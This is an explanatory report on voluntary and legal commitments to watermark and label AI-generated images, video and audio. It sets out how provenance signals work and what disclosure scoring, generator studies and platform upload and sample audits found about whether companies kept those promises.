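# Voluntary commitments on AI-generated media and what later audits found

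## What companies promised and how outsiders check it

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media showing a person, place or event that a viewer could take for genuine. Since 2023, AI companies, social media platforms and film studios have made voluntary commitments about synthetic media, meaning public promises that no law required at the time. Most concern disclosure, which means telling people that what they are seeing or hearing came from AI, or consent, which means using a person's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) only with that person's permission.

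Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, news organisations, academics and campaign groups, set out both promises in *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023). On disclosure, it asked toolmakers to build marks into their output, and platforms to disclose synthetic posts that they confidently detect. On consent, it asked creators to be open about how they obtained informed consent from the people they depict, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive use. It asked broadcasters and other publishers to make sure that those people had agreed to distribution as well as creation. *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, also from Partnership on AI, lists Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and the synthetic media startups Synthesia and Respeecher among the first backers. The backers agreed to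 write up one case a year. Partnership on AI said that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations", so any checking was left to others.

Some of these commitments have since become law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of AI generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, and anyone who publishes a deepfake, other than private individuals, to disclose it. California imposes similar duties on generator makers and extends them to large platforms in January 2027. A check from late 2026 therefore covers both voluntary and legally required behaviour.

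### How a label reaches a viewer

An AI label is a notice on a post that identifies it as AI-generated. Sometimes the person posting adds it by ticking a box, but several platforms promised to find and label AI-generated posts themselves. For this to work, the generator must put a provenance signal into the file, and the signal must survive until the upload. The platform must then look for the signal, recognise it, and display a label where the viewer can see it.

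A provenance signal is machine-readable information about how someone made a file. The most elaborate version is Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the standard. Each file carries a manifest, a set of statements about its origin, edits and any use of AI. The toolmaker signs the manifest cryptographically and binds it to the file, so the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the statements afterwards. A valid manifest identifies a signer, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust that signer. It does not prove that a picture is truthful, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. Ordinary metadata can hold the same "made with AI" statement without a signature, so anyone with editing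 software can alter it.

Unlike metadata, which accompanies the picture, a watermark is part of the picture itself. With an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID, an encoder makes changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice, and a matching decoder finds them later, even in an altered copy. Noise can cause decoding errors, and a watermark holds less information than a manifest, sometimes just an ID number that points to a record elsewhere. Visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner, need no decoder, but novices can remove them and forgers can add them to genuine photographs. Some companies also compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from a finished file and store it to compare with later files.

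Young and colleagues recommend combining the methods, with a watermark containing an ID number that can be used to find the manifest if the metadata is lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar combination. The company has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. It added SynthID in May 2026 because metadata can be lost when an image is uploaded, resized or captured in a screenshot.

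Labelling can fail at any stage, starting with generators that add no signal. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in 8%. The reasons are partly commercial. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, argue that companies may expect marks to put people off their tools, and cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly for fear of losing usage. The largest developers also have a reason to mark AI output, because models trained on it get worse and marks help developers recognise it.

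A signal that a generator adds may later be lost. Many platforms delete metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A platform can read a signal before deleting it, so the deletion matters most when somebody downloads the post and uploads it elsewhere. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, downloaded their own test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. People can also remove signals on purpose to deceive others.

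The platform then has to recognise the marks in uploaded files. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field that the International Press Telecommunications Council, or IPTC, defines for the news industry. The council reported that in tests from early 2026, Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those three platforms had systems for reading marks, but their viewers saw no label. Where a file carries no signal, some platforms use classifiers, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. Classifiers miss some AI-made content and wrongly flag some content that AI did not make. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system applied, but not one based on a firmer signal.

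Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity at Adobe, told the online publication Indicator in October 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without showing it to users. Some labels are also hard to find. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2026 data, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

If each of the four links in such a chain worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of AI-generated files would end up with a visible label. This is only a rough estimate because real failures cluster. When Indicator repeated its tests in March 2026, labelling depended on the combination of AI tool, upload device and platform.

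A missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no conclusion when it finds no signal, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats a manifest as evidence of origin but a missing manifest as no evidence either way. Labels can also mislead, as in the "reversal" attacks Young and colleagues describe, in which someone plants a false signal to make an authentic photograph look synthetic.

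### How common the promises are

For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 web pages, including terms of service and company blogs, from 40 of the most popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven of the 40 had explicit rules on AI-generated posts, and 25 of those had at least partly extended existing rules, such as those on fraud and harassment, to cover AI. Eighteen had rules or practices on disclosure and labelling.

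Those 18 policies vary widely in scope. Fourteen platforms require or encourage users to disclose AI-generated material. OnlyFans and Pixabay want all of it disclosed, while Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube ask for disclosure only when the material looks realistic. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which are more concerned with authorship, ask for it when AI did a significant part of the work. Behance and Flickr only encourage it. Thirteen platforms say they apply labels automatically, and nine describe looking for embedded signals, so fewer than a quarter of the 40 claim to use the chain described above. Only Pinterest and Vimeo explain how to appeal a mistaken label.

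Platforms also disagree on what they are labelling. Only nine define AI-generated content or a related term. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning has generated or modified, while Pixiv's requires AI to have done all or most of the production. A photograph with an AI-altered background could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

Consent promises are harder to count because platforms mostly include them in older rules against impersonation, privacy violations and non-consensual sexual images. SoundCloud's ban on impersonating others now mentions AI, and Pornhub prohibits deepfakes outright. YouTube has announced tools that let people find AI-generated videos that show their faces or imitate their singing.

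Gao and colleagues caution that platforms may not follow their stated policies. Their count measures how many companies have made promises, and it covers large platforms at one point in time.

### Four kinds of evidence

Disclosure scoring grades companies on what they have published about keeping a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke a set of promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each of 16 companies a point for every criterion that its own documents showed it met. The method can cover many companies with little effort, including on matters that no outsider can test, such as who inside a company can copy a model. But it relies on evidence that the companies write themselves. A company can score zero on a criterion because it did nothing, or because it did the work and published nothing about it.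 A point shows only that the company has documented a measure, not that the measure works well. The average score for watermarking and provenance was 92%, but half the companies received full marks because they made no image or audio models and had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

In an upload test, the auditor generates files with AI tools, posts them and records which ones the platform labels. Because the auditor knows the files are AI-generated, every missing label is a miss. The result is closer to a best case than to everyday experience, because the auditor leaves the embedded signals in place, while someone trying to deceive would remove them. It also depends heavily on which tools the auditor picks, since the platform has little to detect if a generator embeds no signal. The tests tend to be small. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 files from a single new account in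 September 2026, making 59 uploads across four platforms, and acknowledge that this may have affected the outcome. To check consent promises, auditors can use a variant of the test in which they ask a tool for an imitation of a real person that the company promised to refuse, and record the response.

In a sample audit, auditors collect real posts, identify the AI-generated ones and count how many carry a label. This method comes closest to what users see in their feeds, but AI-generated posts are hard to identify. In the 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, annotators reviewed 500 posts, and pairs of them reached only moderate to substantial agreement before discussion. They probably missed the most convincing fakes, since five posts in which they had found no clear sign of AI carried a platform's AI label. Sample audits also miss posts that platforms have already removed. The results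 depend on search terms too, as deepfakes found with terms like "deepfake" or "genai" carried labels more often than those found with terms like "war" or "flood".

Platforms, regulators and courts create enforcement records when they act on a post or against a company. The largest collection is the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons each time they restrict content. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) counted 153 million statements tagged "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported removals and only 1.4 million reported labels. Sekwenz warns against concluding from this that platforms hardly ever label. The database counts statements rather than posts, the tag does not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic, and platforms may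 apply labels that they never report. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied in 2026, only Instagram and X appeared to use the tag. A regulator's finding or a court filing can establish in detail what happened in one incident, but gives little idea of how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

Percentages from these methods cannot be compared directly. Wang and colleagues' 84% is the share of criteria for which companies published adequate evidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that four platforms labelled 61% of test uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes that annotators found under risk-related search terms, with both figures gathered within a few weeks. These two results do not conflict, since most of the uploads arrived with their signals intact and the posts found through search may well not have. The 33% is also based on only 43 posts, 14 of them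 labelled, so its margin of error is roughly fourteen percentage points either way even if the posts are treated as a random sample.

Audits of the same kind can also be hard to compare. In Indicator's October 2025 upload test, platforms labeled about a third of posts, but the test included LinkedIn and Pinterest and left out X, so the gap between that result and 61% is not evidence of progress. Earlier sample audits differ in period, platforms, sampling and what they counted as AI-generated. The safest evidence of a trend comes from the same auditor repeating the same test.

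### Promises, harm and verdicts

Whether a company kept its promise is a separate question from whether the promise did any good. Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2026 review of research on labels found mixed results. Several experiments found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content and can help counter misinformation. Others found that a deepfake still influences people who have seen a warning, that a label can lower belief in true claims, and that labelling some posts can make misleading posts without a label more believable. A platform could label everything it promised to and still leave its users open to deception, particularly by people whose tools embed no signals. Some broken promises may also be harmless, such as leaving an AI picture of a sunset unlabelled.

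Each case below ends with a verdict on the company's promise, based on the wording the company chose and the most recent checks.

- Kept: the checks find the company doing what it promised, with lapses rare enough to pass for error.
- Partly kept: the company does some of what it promised, or does it in some products and places, and falls well short in others.
- Kept only after exposure: the company came into line after a journalist, researcher, regulator or injured person had made the failure public. This verdict needs evidence of the order of events.
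- Abandoned: the company withdrew the promise, or stopped the practice and put nothing equivalent in its place.
- Cannot be checked: the evidence sits inside the company, or the wording is too loose for any conduct to breach it. Wang and colleagues ran into loose wording in a promise to work on "protecting children", which could mean blocking abuse images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

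## The 2023 White House commitment to mark AI-generated images, video and audio

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most concerned safety testing, security and research. In the fifth, the companies promised to give users ways to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text.

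Each company agreed to develop a marking system and apply it to images, video and audio from its publicly available products. The mark had to identify the service or model that made the content, but did not have to identify the user. Each company also agreed to develop a tool or programming interface to check whether its own system had made a given file, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

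The commitment did not cover text, content that people can easily distinguish from reality, or content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice. It set no deadline, and companies had to mark only products introduced after they had developed their marking systems, so a slow developer could keep releasing unmarked products. The commitment did not define "robust" or require companies to open their checking tools to the public.

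The July promise also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for a second group of companies that September, used each company's own best model as the benchmark instead. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the industry could have signed and never released a model that the promise covered. A company could release a weaker image generator without marking its images and still keep either version of the promise.

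The September group consisted of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features. Midjourney, Runway and xAI, which all run well-known generators, did not sign, and half of the companies that did had no leading model that made images or audio.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism. It added that breaking them could still be risky, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has acted against companies that broke public promises. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not undo the commitments.

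### What the companies documented

The first reviews appeared a year after the original signing. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. That article did not examine marking. MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, received answers from six, and found that watermarking was one area where companies had taken real steps.

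Wang and colleagues produced the most thorough check of the commitments as a whole by scoring what the companies had disclosed. They drew 30 criteria from phrases in the commitments, two to seven for each commitment, and applied them to the 16 companies, making 480 judgments. They counted only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. Two of the four authors independently scored every item, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 items, or 76%, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. The paper describes the 76% as substantial agreement, but about half of the answers were "yes", so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time.

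Companies met an average of 53% of the criteria in the published version (its abstract gives 54%, and an earlier preprint 52%). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The table breaks down OpenAI's score and gives the averages for each commitment from the Wang and colleagues preprint, which differ slightly from the published figures.

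| Commitment | Criteria | Met by OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Marking images, video and audio | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
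| Using AI on society's problems | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 52% |

OpenAI lost some of its five missing points over documentation. It lost one because its usage policies listed forbidden uses of its models but not intended ones, and another because the report on its o1 model described safety problems without fully describing the model's limitations. Every criterion counts equally, so public reporting, with seven, has more than three times the weight of rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

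The marking commitment has four criteria: marks on audio, marks on images and video, a tool for checking a file's origin, and work on common standards. OpenAI earned all four points. Wang and colleagues credited it with tamper-resistant watermarking of its audiovisual content, a tool that estimated the likelihood that DALL-E 3 had made an image, and membership in C2PA, which develops Content Credentials.

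Marking scored far higher than any other commitment, largely because the eight companies with nothing to mark automatically received full points. The other eight earned 27 of a possible 32 points, still better than the average for any other commitment. Apple lost four of the five missing points. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so by the end of 2024, five months after it signed. Stability AI lost the fifth point because it had published nothing about marking audio.

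The points were also fairly easy to earn. Companies had promised to mark content from every product within the commitment's scope, but a company could earn the point for images by documenting marks on a single product. Meta earned its audio point for introducing AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking speech, and its checking-tool point for saying that it was building tools to recognise marks. In explaining those points, Wang and colleagues mentioned no product in which users could find either one. They also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps.

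A common objection to this kind of scoring is that it counts a lack of published evidence as failure. Wang and colleagues accept part of the objection, since the companies never promised to publish evidence, apart from the commitment on public reporting. They reply that these were high-profile public promises from companies that say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or business, noting that at least one company met each criterion on the security of model weights, the subject on which secrecy is easiest to defend.

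This is a good defence of publishing the scores, but a zero still does not prove that a company broke its promise. The objection matters less for marking than for security, because a mark is meant to be found by people outside the company. A company that marked its images and told nobody would do little for the users it had promised to inform. For this commitment, the more serious error is giving points to companies that announced a mark but applied it inconsistently.

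Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had an average overall score of 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. These comparisons largely overlap because the July group consists of the six forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. The forum members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most models to write about, and the scores cannot show which of these factors explains their higher average.

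### What the generators did

For a 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated pictures with 50 image generators and checked them for marks, because documents cannot show whether a downloaded picture carries one. They found most of the services by searching for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store, and added ten popular models and apps from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They generated at least two images on each service. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a service refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht.

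They then inspected each image's metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and the public Content Credentials checker, and read each service's documentation and any public code. A service passed on machine-readable marking if they found a mark or the provider stated that it used one. It passed on visible labelling only if the saved deepfake image always carried a notice. Overall, 38% of services passed on marking and 8% on labelling, but the rates varied greatly by type of service.

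| Type of service | Services | Machine-readable mark | Mark on only some images | Visible label on every deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the company that built the model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Built on another company's model, which it names | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sold under its own brand, model not named | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

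The 38% figure includes five services that marked only some of their images. Without them, the share falls to 28%.

Five of the 50 services belonged to White House signatories: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All five marked their output in machine-readable form. This is good evidence that these signatories were keeping the basic part of their promise, but weaker evidence that they marked their output because of it. Of the six companies in the sample that ran their own models and had not signed, four, including Midjourney and xAI, also marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that large companies mark images mainly out of self-interest, for example to keep AI-generated pictures out of their own platforms and training data.

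Many of the marks were fragile. Twelve services used metadata, and six of those used only ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone could edit or delete. Only eight used an invisible watermark. For six of the eight, the provider's documentation did not mention the watermark, which came from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their models. Some of those providers may not have known that their images carried it.

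Marks also tended to be missing when one company's model ran inside another company's product. Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI full credit for marking images because it had built Content Credentials into its API. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a watermark in images from the company's own DreamStudio service, but detected no mark in images from SDXL, another Stability AI model, when they ran it on Hugging Face. The commitment did not cover SDXL because Stability AI had released it before signing in September 2023.

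Visible notices were even rarer. Nine services added one in some circumstances, and five of the nine let users remove it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. All nine put the notice on every image, not just deepfakes. Labelling only deepfakes would require software that classifies each prompt, which small companies may struggle to build. Some of the larger services refused the Trump prompt, which prevents that deepfake rather than labelling it.

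These counts could be too low. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not test for a watermark whose detector the company kept private, and where a service had no download button they had to save images in other ways, which may have removed metadata. The study also covered only images and only services with a free option. In their September 2026 test of social media platforms, 15 of the 17 AI-generated files they prepared carried provenance signals. But they chose those files to test platforms, so the result is weak evidence about the small apps that did worst in 2025.

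### How the promise became law

The signatories intended to keep their commitments only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations count. The European Union and California now have such rules, but the United States has no equivalent federal law, so a company could argue either way about whether its 2023 promise still applies.

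Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed marking and disclosure duties since 2 August 2026. Anyone who offers an AI generator under their own name must mark its output, and the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the type of content. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must clearly disclose this by the time someone first sees or hears it. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

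*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) records that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force less than a week before the August date. Systems already on the EU market before 2 August had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks, according to the timeline in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Tests from autumn 2026 therefore included generators that could still legally leave their output unmarked.

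The European rule is much broader than the White House promise. It covers text, weak models as well as powerful ones, free open-source systems, and foreign companies whose products people use in the EU. Its main weakness is that Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the underlying models, so a small app that rents a large company's image model is responsible for the marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the fewest marks among such services. They argue that the few companies that build the models could add sturdier marks more easily, and suggest that regulators could treat a company that sells ready-to-use access to its model as the provider of a system. Enforcement will also have to cross borders, since only three of the 40 services in their sample outside Hugging Face had a provider based in an EU country.

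*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on the watermarking of AI-generated text, reports that about 190 organisations have signed a code of practice under Article 50 and committed themselves to providing detection systems. But the law does not require independent audits of the marks or tests by a common method, and a company can keep control of the only detector. The paper warns that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual". The gap in independent checking is much the same as in 2023, when companies promised checking tools without promising that outsiders could use them.

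California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, follows the White House commitment more closely and, like it, covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and offer users the option of adding a visible one. They must also provide a free public tool for checking whether their system made a file, a point the 2023 commitment left open. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

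Under the Californian law, a company that licenses its generator to others must also require them by contract to preserve the generator's ability to add the hidden disclosure, and must revoke the licence if it learns that they have disabled it. This would help keep marks on the output of apps built on a large company's model, but the law exempts developers below its threshold of a million users, including many that publish models for anyone to download.

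### Verdict

The signatories that make images, video or audio have partly kept this promise. The best evidence in their favour is that all five of the signatories' own services in the 2025 study marked their images when no American or European law required it. Google and OpenAI have also built tools that check for their own marks.

The companies fell short on robustness and in what happened to their models elsewhere. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no invisible watermark in images from ChatGPT, Firefly and Bing Image Creator, only Content Credentials, which a screenshot does not preserve. OpenAI added SynthID to its images only in May 2026, nearly three years after promising a robust system. Apple had the weakest record at the end of 2024, but that evidence is two years old and came only from published documents, so it cannot support a separate verdict on Apple today.

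## Social media platforms' promises to label AI-generated posts

Viewers learn nothing from a mark inside a file until a platform reads it and displays a label. In 2024 several of the largest platforms promised to do this, and Indicator collected some of their statements. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in February that it was important to help people know when the photorealistic content they were seeing was made with AI. In May Patrick Corrigan, a vice president at LinkedIn, committed the company to a service on which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". Google, which owns YouTube, said in September that it was focused on helping people understand how a piece of content was created and changed over time. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, reports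 that TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would label AI-made content. Indicator also counts Pinterest among the platforms that have promised labels.

No platform could keep LinkedIn's promise if it is taken literally, while Google promises only an effort, which almost any conduct would satisfy. The platforms' detailed rules are easier to check. Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the rules of four platforms in August 2026.

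| Platform | What users must label | What the platform says it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Output of Meta's own AI tools; industry-standard signals |
| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people that are AI-generated or significantly edited | TikTok's own AI effects; Content Credentials |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Output of YouTube's own AI tools; Content Credentials; an internal detection system |
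| X | Nothing (labelling is optional) | Not stated |

The rules leave some large gaps. Instagram did not require users to label still images, and a Meta help page gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. TikTok lets users disclose AI content in a caption, sticker or hashtag instead of using the official label, and says only that it "may" add a label itself when it finds Content Credentials.

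X started labelling AI content later than the other platforms. In January 2026 a briefing for the UK Parliament, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that X had no specific AI-labelling measures apart from Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. By August X offered users a label and was applying labels automatically, but it still did not require anyone to disclose AI content. It relies more on banning certain kinds of synthetic and manipulated media.

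Meta's promise grew out of a complaint about a real clip of President Biden, which a Facebook user had edited to loop so that it suggested inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the clip broke no rule, because the relevant rule covered only alterations made with AI. It recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) dates the first new labels to May 2024. Meta added a label when it detected "industry standard AI image indicators" or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI.

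Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw Meta's "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. On Facebook, Meta counted over 380 billion views of the label but only 26 million actions such as clicks, or roughly one for every 15,000 views, and the ratio on Instagram was similar. These counts show that Meta was labeling many posts, but not how well it was keeping its promise, because Meta did not say how many AI-generated posts had gone without a label.

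### Three upload tests

For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is harder to excuse than missing a competitor's, since the same company controlled both the generator and the platform.

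The second audit, in March 2026, tested the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Differences in file format explain much of the March result. According to IPTC, OpenAI and Google put their AI statement inside a Content Credentials manifest, while Meta put the same statement in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only the manifests, so it recognised every image from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex manifest, so it recognised images from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised two of the three generators, which would account for their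 identical 67%. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, so it missed the images from OpenAI and Google, and it recognised only some of Meta's.

To fix this, IPTC proposed that generators write the statement in both places. Meta had a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet it did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images and videos from its own website.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the third test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down a street, and posted the 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X. They also posted the eight videos to YouTube. A day later they checked for labels and deleted the posts. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

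| AI tool | Marks in the files | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Content Credentials, SynthID | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Grok (xAI) | Content Credentials | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
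| OpenAI | Content Credentials (SynthID on the image) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Content Credentials, SynthID | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | Visible watermark only | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
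| Kling AI | Other metadata | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Total | | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 36 of 59 |

Each platform labelled every upload made with its own company's tool (Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube), though there were only six in total. Indicator had found the opposite at Google and Meta eleven months earlier. The platforms labelled 30 of the 53 uploads made with other tools.

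Eleven of the 17 files carried Content Credentials that a public checker could verify. Instagram labelled all 11. TikTok and X labelled seven each, though not the same seven, and YouTube labelled three of the five it received. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials, but it labelled Grok's files and not OpenAI's. One possible reason is that generators were using different versions of the standard, a problem IPTC found in March.

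Some labels cannot have come from metadata. Luma's files had only a visible logo, yet Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of them. Kling's and HappyHorse's videos contained the same metadata statement, but Instagram and YouTube labelled only HappyHorse's. Presumably these platforms also use classifiers, or look for marks that the four tools in the study could not detect.

The platforms' processing removed most of the original marks, but TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some files.

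### Why the three results are not a trend

The increase from 33% through the March figures to 61% is not reliable evidence of steady progress, because each test measured something different. Indicator's first audit included TikTok's in-app tool, while its second used only Google, Meta and OpenAI generators. Google also attached Content Credentials more consistently by the second audit, so a platform could have improved its score without changing anything. The September test replaced LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best performers in March, with X, the worst in September, and added seven generators.

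A fairer comparison keeps only the September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. TikTok labelled three of those five, against about a third in March, and YouTube labelled one of two, against about half. These samples are too small to show a change in either direction. But Instagram went from labelling 15 of 105 files to labelling all five. If its true rate had still been 14%, five labels in a row would have been very unlikely, even allowing for all five files coming from one account on one day. The simplest explanation is that Instagram started reading Content Credentials between March and September.

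### What labels real posts carried

In an early 2024 study summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, DiResta and Goldstein looked at 120 popular Facebook pages that posted a lot of AI-generated images and found no platform labels on them. Meta had not yet introduced its labels. The sample audits since then have all found some labels but also many gaps in labelling.

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues collected the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #trump, #pope, #health and #history on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. They chose topics unrelated to AI to see what AI-generated content people would come across without looking for it. Two people coded each post without seeing its hashtags or any label. The coders disagreed on about 4% of posts after a first round and settled those by discussion.

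About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and more than 80% of that imagery was photorealistic. In two collections ten days apart, 58% and then 41% of the AI-generated videos had no disclosure of any kind. Stanusch and colleagues counted hashtags and captions as disclosure, so these figures understate how many videos lacked a TikTok label. On Instagram they found only 13 AI-generated posts, three of them labelled, which is too few to calculate a reliable rate.

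Creators had added all but one of the labels on the TikTok videos. TikTok had told EU regulators in a risk report that it had labelled more than four million AI-generated videos within a year. Both statements can be true, since four million is a small number on a platform of TikTok's size. In August 2025, an AI Forensics follow-up examined TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI-generated posts. It found creators' labels on 30% of their posts, caption disclosures on another 12%, and TikTok's own label on 1%.

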